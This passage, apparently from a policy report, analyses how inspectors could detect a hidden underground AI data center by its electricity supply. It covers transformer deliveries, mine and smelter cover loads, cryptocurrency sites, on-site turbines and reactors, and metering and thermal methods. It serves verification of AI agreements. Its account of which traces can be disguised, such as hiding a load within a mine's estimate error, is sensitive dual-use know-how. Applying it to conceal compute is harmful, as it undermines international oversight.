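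Such journeys involve many people. Crowley's list of expected approvals for Kidston includes the port, the state transport department, the police, the railway, the local councils, and the owners of overhead electricity and telephone lines. Engineers also had to check the bridges, and the planned trailer would have overloaded one of them by 5%. If a country imports its transformers, foreign manufacturers, shippers and port workers would also know about the delivery, which makes it a strong trace.

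A country that makes its own transformers could keep most of those records from foreigners. The transformers might also attract little notice on the road. In Jiangsu province, the utility recently added a single 1,000 MVA transformer to an existing substation (Power Line, *SGCC and CSG complete 500 kV grid projects in Jiangsu and Guizhou*, 2026). That is more than three times the capacity our 150 MW site would need. One district of Shanghai gained four 220 kV projects and eight 110 kV substations in five years (Wang, *New power station opens in Shanghai*, 2026). Amid that much construction, three more 100 MVA transformers would stand out only if someone saw where they went.

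The best place to look is therefore the portal. At Kidston, the plan was to unload equipment onto a prepared pad outside and leave it there until the cavern was ready. A transformer stored on such a pad could appear in several satellite images, but it might appear in none if it were taken straight inside.

#### Orders

Few companies make large transformers, and demand exceeds their capacity. In 2025 and 2026, buyers in Europe and North America often waited two to four years for one, far longer than the average in 2010. An importing country would have to order one well before its data center opened, and the manufacturer would ask about the voltage, the cooling and the route to the site. Investigators with access to the manufacturer's order book would learn the transformer's exact rating, which satellite images can't show.

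Transformer orders are much weaker evidence if the manufacturer answers to the government hiding the site. China is the world's largest transformer producer, and a state-owned utility there could order three extra units, supposedly for an ordinary substation. To notice that some had never arrived, inspectors would have to use serial numbers to track individual transformers from the factory to their foundations. A defector or subcontractor might also reveal the order, but inspectors can't rely on that when planning a search.

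#### Openings in the ground

ABB's *Going underground* says that 98% of an underground substation can be out of sight, leaving only access points and cooling ducts. ABB sells these substations, so the figure is best read as a sales claim, but the substations do still need these openings. Being able to make its own transformers doesn't help a country remove the openings.

At Fordow, satellite images from 2009 showed construction around a ventilation shaft and, on the other side of the ridge, a small service structure that workers soon covered with earth. Albright and Faragasso matched these two openings to two groups of three bomb holes from June 2025. They also used captured Iranian plans of the site, so images alone might not have been enough. Because the service structure was visible only briefly, regular images during construction are more useful than a sharp one taken years later.

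At a data center, though, a ventilation opening is weak evidence of transformers in particular, because they produce too little of the heat to require noticeably larger ducts.

#### Where the grid connection begins

At Nant de Drance, the cables run through the access tunnel for 6.5 km to a substation at Châtelard, where a 12.5 km overhead line begins. A cable in a tunnel leaves no trench, so an observer might see no sign of the route between the halls and the substation. But the cable still has to join the wider grid at a substation. That connection is probably the hardest trace to remove for a country with its own transformer industry, because it comes from the grid and not from buying equipment.

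A visible breaker is weaker evidence of the size of the load than a visible transformer. A common 220 kV breaker rated at 2,000 amperes can carry 762 MVA, almost five times what a 150 MW site draws.

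## Sharing a supply with a mine or other heavy industry

A mine or smelter already has a high-voltage line, large transformers and a reason to use a lot of electricity. A data center that shared this supply might not need a new grid connection, which is otherwise one of the hardest traces to remove. Teague and colleagues point out that builders can pass off the construction of an underground site as mining. They think a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be even easier to hide, because its deliveries and staff would attract little notice. They add that after construction, both kinds of site may be easier to detect than an underwater one.

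Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about detection and suggest that watching power grids and off-grid generators could reveal large data centers. When a data center shares its supply with a mine or other heavy industry, this works only if an outsider can tell how much electricity the declared business needs.

### Electricity use at underground mines

An underground mine needs electricity to hoist ore, drive ventilation fans, pump out water and crush rock. Many metal mines also have a mill on the surface, which grinds the ore and separates out the valuable part. Natural Resources Canada's *Benchmarking the energy consumption of Canadian underground bulk mines* (2005) compares 11 mines and five of their base-metal mills. Cilliers's *Benchmarking electricity use of deep-level mines* (2016) breaks down electricity use at a typical deep mine in South Africa, where some mines reach 4,000 meters.

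| Activity | Canadian mines, kWh-equivalent per tonne of ore | Typical deep South African mine, share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | 28–55 | 8% (with cooling) |
| Hoisting | 4–21 | 14% |
| Pumping | 2–8 | 18% |
| Underground crushing | 0.2–1.5 | – |
| Compressed air | – | 21% |
| All underground work | 58–143 | – |
| Milling and other processing | 31–111 | 4% |

For a mine that hoists 10,000 tonnes a day, the Canadian figures come to 24–60 MW underground and another 13–46 MW in the mill. The electrical load would be somewhat lower, because the figures are in kilowatt-hour equivalents, which include the energy in diesel, gas and explosives.

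An analyst who counts a mine's fuel as electricity can greatly overestimate how much power the mine needs. *Mining legacy processes setting the industry behind in sustainability targets* reports that copper sites use about 55% of their energy for mining and the rest for processing, and that diesel supplies 60% of the energy used for mining. Electricity is then at most 67% of the total. For a copper mine that needs 120 MW of electricity, the analyst would expect a meter reading of about 180 MW. A reading of 150 MW would therefore not seem suspicious, even though it includes 30 MW that the mine doesn't use.

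The share of energy that each activity uses also varies too much for an analyst to rely on figures from another country. Ventilation uses nearly half of the underground energy at the median Canadian mine, though that figure probably includes some gas for heating the air in winter. In the South African mine, pumping uses more than twice as much electricity as ventilation and cooling combined.

Hoisting ore from deep underground takes relatively little power. Lifting a tonne by 1,000 meters takes 2.7 kWh before losses, so lifting 10,000 tonnes a day would require little more than 1 MW. Depth also increases the power needed for cooling, fans and pumps, because deeper rock is hotter and the air and water have farther to travel.

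### Subtracting the mine's load

To look for a hidden user, an analyst can estimate the power that the declared activity needs and subtract it from the site's total:

Unexplained load = total load − estimated load of the declared activity

CIA economists tried this in the Urals in the late 1950s. According to Lowenhaupt, they estimated how much electricity an area generated and how much its ordinary users consumed, and attributed the difference to the atomic plants. They worked in kilowatt-hours because most industrial loads vary. Their managers doubted that this method, Reeves's, or the two together would ever give reliable results.

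For a mine, the analyst multiplies the ore tonnage by the energy used per tonne at that type of mine and mill. Cilliers used the records of South African mines to develop more detailed models, which relate each system's electricity use to ore output and depth. Some models also include the season, the location or the amount of water seeping from the rock.

#### A 120 MW mine with a hidden load

Suppose a mine and its mill draw 120 MW. A 30 MW data center at the same site would raise the metered total to 150 MW, and a 100 MW data center would raise it to 220 MW. The analyst knows the total from the meter but has to estimate the mine's share.

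In the Canadian data, energy use per tonne has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 26% among the 11 mines and 62% among the five mills. If the two vary independently, the standard deviation for a mine and mill together is about 29%, or 35 MW for this site. An analyst who knows the tonnage but little else can expect an error of roughly that size.

| Error in the mine estimate | Error in MW | 30 MW data center, as a multiple of the error | 100 MW data center, as a multiple of the error |
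|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 12 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| 29% | 35 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 60 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The error in the mine estimate must be below 25% for the 30 MW load to exceed it, and below 83% for the 100 MW load. An analyst would probably want the unexplained load to be at least twice the error before making an accusation. That requires an error of at most 12.5% for the 30 MW data center and 42% for the 100 MW one.

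Tonnage alone is therefore enough to make an extra 100 MW load suspicious, but not an extra 30 MW. With NVIDIA's current racks, 30 MW could provide as much computing power as about 53,000–61,000 H100s, whereas the same supply could run only about 15,000–17,000 actual H100s. More efficient chips make the subtraction method weaker, because the same error in megawatts corresponds to more computing power.

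An analyst with several years of the mine's own bills and production records could estimate its expected electricity use much more accurately, since many of the differences between mines would no longer matter. But the analyst still couldn't tell what caused any extra use from the amount alone. Cilliers designed the South African models to find inefficient equipment, and a mine with leaking air pipes or worn pumps would also use more electricity than expected.

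The method is much weaker without a meter. If an analyst infers the 220 MW total from the substation with an error of 20%, the total is uncertain by 44 MW. Assuming the errors are independent, combining this with the 35 MW error for the mine gives about 56 MW (the square root of the sum of their squares). The data center's 100 MW load is less than twice this combined error.

#### Smelters

An aluminum smelter passes a large direct current through molten salt to separate the metal from its ore. This takes roughly 13–15 MWh per tonne of aluminum, a much narrower range than for a mine. A 500 MW smelter running all year would produce about 310,000 tonnes, which an analyst can check against sales and shipments.

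But the smelter is so large that a 7% error is still 35 MW, as much as the error for the 120 MW mine. A 30 MW data center could therefore go unnoticed. To explain an extra 100 MW, the operator would have to claim to have made more than 60,000 tonnes of aluminum a year that nobody had received.

### Load over a day and a week

Two sites with the same average load can use electricity at different times.

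| Site | Over a day | Over a week |
|---|---|---|
| Underground mine | Fans run steadily, while hoisting and drilling follow the shifts; pumps may run more when power is cheap | Lower on days without production, but fans and pumps continue |
| Aluminum smelter | Nearly flat | Nearly flat, because the metal can solidify if power is off for more than a few hours |
| Cryptocurrency site | Flat, with steep drops when power is expensive | More drops in hot or cold weather, when the grid is short of power |
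| AI training | Flat, with brief dips when equipment fails | Flat until the training run ends |

Power can dip often during training. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also describes training power rising and falling about once a second, but an hourly meter averages out these swings.

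A data center that shares a mine's supply mostly adds a constant load to the mine's demand. If the mine alone draws between 90 and 140 MW during the day, adding 100 MW makes the range 190–240 MW. The daily swing is still 50 MW, but it falls from 36% of the peak to 21%. Such a change could mean that the site has another steady user, or only that the mine has installed more ventilation fans.

A strike, holiday or accident that stops production gives a clearer test. Suppose that the fans and pumps keep running and use a third of the mine's usual 120 MW. The load should then fall to about 40 MW. With the 30 MW data center it would fall only to 70 MW, and with the 100 MW one only to 140 MW, which is more than the working mine needs. The 29% error also shrinks, from about 35 MW to 12 MW, so the 30 MW load is 2.5 times the error instead of smaller than it.

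The operator could pause the computers when the mine shuts down, though this would delay the training. Many large mines also run around the clock and seldom stop, so an inspector might wait months for a useful shutdown.

#### Who can see the load curve

The utility normally meters the connection and records the load at regular intervals. The grid operator may monitor a large customer continuously, and the mine's own engineers can often see separate readings for the hoists, fans and mill. A foreign analyst with satellite images has none of these readings, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat power monitoring as a method that needs the utility's cooperation. If the utility belongs to the government that is hiding the data center, a treaty would have to give inspectors access to the original meter records or let them install their own meter.

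Even a government can have trouble getting data on a site's energy use in its own country. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* reports that private contracts with utilities often keep the energy use of large cryptocurrency sites from the public.

### What a mine cannot explain

A mine is good cover for building an underground data center because it gives the owner a reason to dig tunnels, remove rock and bring in heavy electrical equipment. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish data centers from other projects.

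The cover is harder to maintain once the computers are running, because the mine's output has to match its electricity use. At the average energy use of the Canadian mines and mills, the 120 MW site would process about 18,000 tonnes of ore a day. To explain another 100 MW, it would have to process about 15,000 tonnes more, or 5.6 million tonnes a year. If the ore left by rail, the extra ore would fill 150 wagons a day at 100 tonnes each.

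If the mill is on site, most of the ore ends up as tailings, the finely ground waste that mines usually store in large ponds. At 1.5 tonnes per cubic meter, the extra 5.6 million tonnes would raise a pond of one square kilometer by 3.7 meters a year. Mines put some tailings back underground to fill old workings, but even if half went there, the pond should still rise by almost 2 meters a year. Repeated satellite measurements could show whether it had. For a 30 MW load, the rise would be about 1.1 meters, or half that with backfilling. An ordinary change in the ore or the mill could easily account for a difference that small.

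Waste rock is a less reliable check than tailings. Miners remove it to reach the ore, so its quantity depends on the shape of the deposit, and digging halls for a data center would add to it. Large new rock piles without a matching rise in ore output may come from excavation for some other purpose, or from opening a new section of the mine.

The layout of the power supply can provide another clue. Mines normally have a second line and backup generators because the fans, pumps and hoists that keep people underground safe need secure power. They have less reason to keep enough spare capacity to run the mill through every failure. The case for a data center is stronger if the firm capacity covers the entire load and a separate group of feeders leads underground to an area with no mining.

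Inspectors with access to the site could follow those feeders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes adapting the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design so that inspectors could look for hidden rooms. In a mine with many kilometers of tunnels, they could start that search along the power cables.

### Cryptocurrency mines

A cryptocurrency site is the closest match for a hidden data center, because it is a building full of computers. People earn Bitcoin and some other digital currencies by running computers that guess the answers to mathematical puzzles, which is also called mining. The computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and no ore, metal or waste rock leaves the site.

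The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identifies 137 sites. The agency found maximum loads for 101 of them, totaling 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW per site. Two sites on the grounds of a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, could each need up to 500 MW. Based on information from only a few operators, the agency assumed that sites use about 80% of their maximum on average.

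The agency's search shows how hard energy accounting can be, even when most operators aren't hiding. It used company reports, news articles and replies to letters from Congress, yet it had no capacity figure for 36 of the sites it knew about. It planned a mandatory survey for 2024 and then discontinued it. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better tracking of these sites as an option for the federal government.

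The agency had more success where operators had to report how much electricity they generated and used on site. At five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply from 2021, when cryptocurrency miners moved in, and the plants began using a larger share of their output on site. This is good evidence that regular reports can reveal a new load. But the agency already knew which plants to examine from press articles and company reports, so this doesn't show that it could have found unknown sites the same way.

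#### Checking a site's Bitcoin output

Bitcoin mining does have an output that an analyst can compare with the load. A miner's share of new bitcoin depends on how many guesses its machines make per second. Dividing the site's power by the energy per guess gives the expected rate:

Guesses per second = power / energy per guess

An efficient recent bitcoin-mining machine uses about 20 joules to make a trillion guesses, so a 100 MW mine could make 5 million trillion guesses per second. At 30 joules per trillion guesses, the same output would require 150 MW. An analyst who knows the mine's output but not its machine model could therefore miss a 50 MW data center.

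Publicly traded bitcoin miners often publish their output. The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Riot Platforms, which operates one of the Rockdale sites, produced 460 bitcoin in December 2025. A private or state-owned operator could keep its output secret, or buy bitcoin and claim to have mined it. Inspectors would want payment records from the site's mining pool and a count of the machines.

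The load curve may offer a simpler way to tell an AI data center from a cryptocurrency site. Electricity is a cryptocurrency site's main operating cost, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration notes that sites often cut their use when power prices rise or the grid operator pays them to stop. AI computing earns more per megawatt-hour, and a training run loses time whenever it stops. A supposed cryptocurrency site that runs at full power through every price spike is therefore suspicious unless it has a fixed-price contract.

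#### From Bitcoin to AI at Rockdale

One site in Rockdale has gone from smelting to Bitcoin mining and then to AI. Connect CRE's *Riot Signs AMD to Enormous Lease Agreement at Former Alcoa Plant Site* describes Riot's purchase of 200 acres there and its lease to the chip designer AMD. According to Bitcoin Magazine, the property has a 700 MW grid connection. Riot agreed to provide 25 MW of IT power in phases between January and May 2026.

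Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases* reports that Riot completed those 25 MW on time and is building another 25 MW for AMD. A second tenant has leased 191 MW of IT power for 20 years. Riot's law firm, Foley & Lardner, identifies this tenant only as "a leading frontier AI lab" in *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease at Rockdale*.

The 191 MW could run about 130,000 H100s, or enough of NVIDIA's current racks to match the computing power of about 470,000 H100s. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, all 241 MW of leased IT power would draw 289–337 MW from the grid, less than half the connection's capacity. Riot could therefore supply both tenants without a larger high-voltage line, and an analyst watching only the line might see no change.

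The buildings do have to change, because AI servers need fast network links between the chips, heavier cooling and usually batteries or generators. Bitcoin machines can run in simple sheds or shipping containers with fans, and they can stop during a power failure without losing much work. At Rockdale all of this is above ground and Riot announced it publicly, so the case shows how quickly an existing supply can serve AI, but not how well an operator could hide the change. If the site were inside a mountain, the clearest outside signs would be new cooling equipment, more generators and deliveries of servers.

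## Generating power on site

A data center that generates its own electricity may need only a small power line, or none, so its grid connection can understate its power supply. xAI's Colossus 2, on the Tennessee-Mississippi border, took no power from the grid in May 2026. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, puts the capacity of the site's gas turbines at about 1,300 MW.

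Generators also leave traces, because they need fuel or water and most produce more heat than electricity. The table compares four ways to supply 150 MW, assuming typical efficiencies.

| Source | Equipment | Fuel or water | Waste heat | What shows outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines, 35% efficient | 10 of 16.5 MW, or 3 of 50 MW | 1 million m³ of gas a day | 280 MW | Exhaust stacks, air intakes, gas pipeline |
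| Diesel engines, 42% efficient | 60 of 2.5 MW | 860,000 liters a day | 210 MW | Exhausts, fuel tanks, about 29 tanker trucks a day |
| Hydropower, 300 m drop, 90% efficient | One or more turbines | 57 m³ of water a second | 17 MW | Reservoir, water intake and outlet |
| Nuclear reactor, 25% efficient | 600 MW of reactor heat | Little fuel, 11 m³ of cooling water a second | 450 MW | Warm water or cooling towers |

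This waste heat adds to the roughly 150 MW that the data center itself gives off. With gas turbines, the site would release almost three times as much heat as one that got the same electricity through a power line.

### Gas turbines

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot gas spins a shaft that drives a generator. The fuel it needs follows from its efficiency:

Gas flow = P / (η × h)

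P is the electrical output, η is the efficiency, and h is the heat released by burning a cubic meter of natural gas at normal pressure, about 36 megajoules. At 35% efficiency, generating 150 MW requires burning 11.9 cubic meters of gas a second, or about 1 million a day.

A pipeline about 20 centimeters across, running at 50 times atmospheric pressure, could carry this much gas 10 km. Its trench would be narrower than that of a large high-voltage cable and could be mistaken for that of an ordinary gas main. The gas company's meter would be better evidence than the trench. Without a pipeline, the site would need about 35 tanker trucks of liquefied gas a day.

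The exhaust is harder to overlook. Most of the 280 MW of waste heat leaves in exhaust gas at around 500 °C. About half a tonne of this gas comes out each second, filling about 1,100 cubic meters. In a tunnel 6 meters wide and 6 high, like the one planned at Kidston, it would move at about 110 km/h. A gas plant inside a mountain would therefore need large openings to the surface, with a plume of hot gas above them. A steam turbine that runs on the exhaust heat can raise the efficiency to about 55%. The site would then burn about a third less gas and release about 120 MW of waste heat, but it would also have to cool the steam.

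Emissions permits are another way to check fuel use. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that 41 turbines planned for Colossus 2 could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The turbines total about 1,200 MW, so 150 MW would produce about 750,000 tons a year, close to what the gas flow above implies. A government hiding a site wouldn't publish such a permit.

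### Colossus in Memphis

At xAI's Colossus 1 (xAI is now part of SpaceX, as SpaceXAI), the turbines arrived before most of the grid power. According to Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to the company about its turbines, at least 16 were in place by June 12, 2024, with a combined capacity of 105 MW. The existing substation next door could supply only 8 MW. Cleanview reports that the first computers started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived.

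| Date | Site | Grid supply | Turbines on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Colossus 1 | 8 MW | At least 16 (105 MW) |
| Spring 2025 | Colossus 1 | 150 MW | 35 |
| May 2026 | Colossus 1 | 300 MW | 12 (198 MW) |
| August 2025 | Colossus 2 | None | 18 |
| January 2026 | Colossus 2 | None | At least 27 |
| May 2026 | Colossus 2 | None | 57–59 (about 1,300 MW) |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | None reported | At least 60 (1,445 MW or more) |
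| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | None reported | 69 |

The figure of 300 MW of grid power at Colossus 1 is partly an inference. The utility had only announced the second 150 MW, and Cleanview concluded from satellite images that its substation was finished. Grid power and the remaining turbines together gave the site about 500 MW.

Colossus 2 gets its power through medium-voltage lines from turbines at a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi. The old station still has high-voltage lines to a nearby gas plant, but the data center took no utility power, so an analyst who treated those lines as its supply would have been wrong.

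SpaceXAI said there were 69 temporary turbines in a statement that Larkin (2026) dates to July 30, 2026. It planned to start removing them as early as August and finish by July 2027, while building a permanent 1,200 MW plant under its air permit.

#### How outsiders counted the turbines

Outsiders could learn little from permits at first. Mississippi's regulator let the company run the temporary turbines without air permits as long as it removed each one within 12 months, according to Scientific American. Much of the public count of turbines therefore came from images.

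According to the Federation of American Scientists, the turbines at Colossus 1 are recognizable from above by their circular exhaust stacks and the square air filters beside them. The turbines stand in rows facing the same way. Backup generators are smaller and look like plain, pale shipping containers.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, used photographs from a small plane to count 35 turbines at Colossus 1 on March 31, 2025. According to Pallone, the number rose to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026, but those dates are probably a year too late. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, the same number that Cleanview counted the following May.

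An ordinary photograph shows how many turbines a site has, but not how many are running. According to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, thermal images released in April 2025 showed that xAI had been operating more than 30 turbines at Colossus 1. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes drone footage from January 2026 that showed turbines running at Southaven too.

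Turbine counts at Southaven went out of date quickly. Environmental and civil rights groups believed there were 33 turbines when they sued in April 2026, and the state regulator later confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Court records cited by Pallone show an increase from 27 to 57 between March 24 and May 9, so the counts may differ largely because they were made on different dates. Cleanview's count was close to the company's figures, and its capacity estimate was about 10% below the 1,445 MW the company gave for 60 turbines.

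The fuel supply is less clear. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reports that xAI built a gas main for Colossus 1. Cleanview says only a small domestic gas line serves Colossus 2, but generating 1,300 MW at 35% efficiency would take about 9 million cubic meters of gas a day, far more than such a line could carry. Cleanview may be describing the supply to the data center buildings and not to the power station across the state border.

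All these turbines stood in the open, and the company was not trying to hide them from satellites. Colossus is strong evidence that a large AI site can run without the grid and that outsiders can count its generators when they are visible, but it doesn't show that anyone could count generators inside a mountain.

### Diesel engines

Large data centers normally have enough diesel generators to keep running through a power failure, so the presence of 60 generators doesn't show that a site makes its own electricity every day. Fuel deliveries are better evidence, because a backup generator runs for a few hours a month in tests, while supplying 150 MW from diesel would burn 860,000 liters a day. Two weeks of fuel would fill 12,000 cubic meters of tanks.

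A pipeline or a railway could replace the trucks, but running a data center on diesel for years would still be expensive. Diesel is more plausible for a smaller site, or for a few months while the owner waits for another power supply.

### A neighboring hydropower station

A hydropower station needs no fuel deliveries, and its output depends on the flow of water and the height it falls:

P = 9.81 × Q × H × η

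P is the power in kilowatts, Q the flow in cubic meters a second, H the drop in meters and η the efficiency. Generating 150 MW takes a flow of 57 cubic meters a second with a 300-meter drop, or 17 with a 1,000-meter drop.

If a hydroelectric station is already inside a mountain, a cable to computers in a neighboring hall might never come to the surface. The reservoir, intake and outgoing power line would look the same, but the station would send less electricity to the grid. An analyst could look for this by comparing the power it exports with the water it uses, provided the operator reports both honestly. Estimating the water use from rainfall and reservoir levels would be rougher, and a wet or dry year could hide a difference of many megawatts.

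The data center would also need power in dry months. A station that averages half its capacity needs 300 MW of turbines to produce an average of 150 MW, and a reservoir or a grid connection to supply power when output is low. A pumped-storage station such as Dinorwig can't provide this supply by itself, because it uses more electricity to pump water uphill than it gets back.

### Reactors of naval size

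Scher and Thiergart point out that American naval reactors each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and that there are at least 100 of them. They think a government could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for AI training, though not easily. They give this as one reason to track chips instead of relying on finding data centers.

Naval reactors have about the right output for a 150 MW site. A country with experience of nuclear submarines knows how to build compact reactors that run for years between refuelings, so observers couldn't expect to see regular fuel deliveries. But the existing reactors are in use on warships, where much of their power turns the propellers. A land-based version would need larger generators, and a site might need several submarine-sized reactors.

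Such a reactor would also be hard to cool discreetly. At 25% efficiency, it would produce 600 MW of heat to make 150 MW of electricity. The computers would turn that electricity back into heat, so the site would have to get rid of all 600 MW. The reactor's 450 MW of waste heat alone would warm 11 cubic meters of river water a second by 10 °C.

Soviet planners recognized this problem in 1945. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, quotes Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet atomic project, warning that steam from cooling towers would give away the first plutonium plant. The planners moved the plant to a lake, where it would not need the towers.

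Scher and Thiergart's suggestion is therefore technically plausible, but they don't work out the cooling, construction or staffing, which determine whether the site could stay secret. The suggestion also matters less for the evasion that worries them most, in which a country spreads its training over many small sites. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, and one 16.5 MW gas turbine could supply more than twice that.

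### The underground reactors at Zheleznogorsk

The Soviet Union put much larger reactors inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk (once code-named Krasnoyarsk-26), a closed Siberian city on the Yenisei River. *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) describes three reactors there, 200–250 meters underground, which started up in 1958, 1961 and 1964. Each produced 1,600–1,800 MW of heat. They mainly made plutonium for weapons, but the third also supplied heat and electricity to the local population until it shut down in 2010. Converting less than a tenth of one reactor's heat into electricity would power a 150 MW data center.

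#### How Western intelligence learned of the site

Soon after construction began in 1950, Western intelligence knew roughly where the site was, but not what it was for. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls a defector's report from early 1951 that many trainloads of mining equipment had gone there from East Germany. The defector assumed the Soviets were mining uranium. By 1952, an official Soviet list no longer included the administrative centers in the area. A German prisoner of war who had worked on the site later described many kilometers of concrete-lined tunnels, but he knew of them only from hearsay.

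In early 1957, the Americans recovered a camera balloon with photographs of a new city and what looked like a vast mine. They sent a U-2 spy plane that August, but clouds hid the site. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) describes a CIA report from the same year, based on an account from someone who had been inside. The source said the plant was entirely underground and that great heat rose from the elevator shaft. Some people there were convinced it was an atomic installation. Bukharin writes that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified all the Soviet centers that produced material for nuclear weapons, which include this one.

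People and construction revealed the site, and its electricity supply seems to have played little part. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), which uses the CIA's name for the site, lists a main substation on the Krasnoyarsk grid and two 35 kV lines to the underground area. At 800 amperes each, the lines could together carry about 92 MW. An analyst could not have learned from the lines that three reactors were running inside, or that one of the reactors generated electricity.

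The first two reactors drew cooling water from the river and discharged it back, and in 1990 Soviet scientists traced radioactive contamination more than 800 km downstream. A modern reactor with a closed cooling circuit should release far less radioactivity, but it would still have to release its heat.

Zheleznogorsk shows that a government can run large reactors inside a mountain for decades. It is weaker evidence that a new site could be kept secret. More than 27,000 prisoners were working there in 1953, and satellites now photograph construction far more often than balloons and spy planes could. But a site with a few naval-size reactors would be a smaller project and might attract less attention.

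### Adding generation to the limit set by the line

A power line limits only what a site can take from the grid. An analyst who wants the limit on its total supply has to check separately for generation:

Maximum supply = what the lines can bring in + what the site can generate

Adding grid power and on-site generation for May 2026 gives 300 + 198 = 498 MW for Colossus 1 and 0 + 1,300 = 1,300 MW for Colossus 2. The CIA had a similar case in 1957, when U-2 photographs of the atomic complex near Tomsk showed both an on-site power station of about 400 MW and connections to the grid.

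Adding the capacity of the power line to that of the on-site generators can overstate the load if the generators only run in emergencies. A site with a 150 MW line and 150 MW of backup diesel generators probably draws up to 150 MW, not 300 MW. If the site exports electricity, as a hydropower station does, the analyst has to subtract the exports to find what it uses.

A small power line is therefore a weak reason to rule out a mountain as the site of an underground data center. A 13.8 kV circuit carrying 800 amperes can bring in only about 18 MW, but the same site could run a 150 MW data center if it also has a gas pipeline and exhaust openings, or a power station next door.

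## Measuring the load instead of the capacity

A site with 300 MVA of transformers could be drawing 150 MW or almost nothing. To find the load, an observer has to measure something that changes with the current.

| Method | What responds to the load | Working range | Whose help the observer needs | Demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | Current and voltage | At the connection | Utility or site owner | Routine billing |
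| Thermal satellite | Temperature of outdoor transformers | From orbit | Nobody's | Identifies active units, but gives no load in MW |
| Magnetic sensor | Field around the conductors | About 100 m | Access to land near the line | Maps lines from the air, but not their load |
| Sound or vibration sensor | Hum of transformers, fans and pumps | Up to about 1 km | Access to land near the site | Detected a 1 MW tunneling machine |
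| Grid sensors | Power swings within seconds | Nearby substations | Grid operator | Traced 10–15 MW swings to one data center |

### The utility meter

At a high-voltage connection, instrument transformers reduce the current and voltage to levels that a meter can handle, and the meter multiplies them to get the power. Billing meters for large customers are typically accurate to about 0.5%, which is less than 1 MW for a 150 MW load. An estimate of the load from the size of a power transformer can be wrong by a factor of two.

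The meter measures only power from the grid, so it would have read zero at Colossus 2. Outsiders also need permission to see the readings. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors could clamp their own meter onto a facility's incoming cable, so they wouldn't have to trust the operator's equipment. They would need a clamp for each conductor, because the three currents of a balanced circuit add up to zero and a single clamp around all of them would detect nothing.

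Even without any cooperation, someone could place a sensor on or beside the line to track the current over time. Distortions in the current's waveform could indicate what kind of equipment the site runs. In *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) judged this kind of sensing promising at distances of up to about 100 meters. They wrote the study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the U.S. government. They found most measurements from farther away feasible but difficult, and expected more from small sensors near the site. They also agreed with earlier studies that no single technique reveals what an underground facility does.

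### Heat from transformers and lines

Because the heat from its windings rises with the square of the current, each 100 MVA transformer in the earlier example loses 0.05 MW when idle but 0.40 MW at full load. For a naturally cooled transformer, the temperature of the oil above the surrounding air follows roughly:

Temperature rise = rise at full load × (loss / loss at full load)^0.8

If the rise at full load is 55 °C, three of these transformers would warm up as follows.

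| Site load | Loss per transformer | Oil temperature above the air |
|---|---|---|
| None, but switched on | 0.05 MW | 10 °C |
| 75 MW | 0.07 MW | 14 °C |
| 150 MW | 0.15 MW | 25 °C |
| 285 MW | 0.40 MW | 55 °C |

A thermal camera close to the substation could distinguish these cases, but doing so from a satellite is harder. SatVu sells satellite thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters, so each pixel covers about 12 square meters. The 75 MVA transformer described earlier would span only three pixels, most of which would include some cooler gravel. If half of a pixel shows a transformer 25 °C warmer than the ground, the whole pixel appears about 15 °C warmer. An analyst who assumed the transformer was only 15 °C warmer would estimate a load of about 80 MW instead of 150 MW.

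Sunshine also heats the tanks, wind cools them, and fans can make a transformer cooler just as its load rises. The oil takes a few hours to warm or cool, so an image reflects the average load over that time, which matters little for a data center with a steady load. Teague and colleagues note that SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite uses a single infrared band, from about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. Measuring the absolute temperature of the sea requires two bands at longer wavelengths, to correct for water vapor in the air. An analyst can avoid some of these problems by comparing similar transformers in the same image, or the same transformer on different nights.

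SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) presents an image of a Bitcoin site in Rockdale, Texas, and says the image reveals which substation units are under load. The claim is plausible, since a transformer that is switched off would be as cool as its surroundings. But the company is advertising its images, and it gives neither a load in megawatts nor an error rate. The method also requires outdoor transformers, so it would fail at Lefdal.

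#### Conductors and sag

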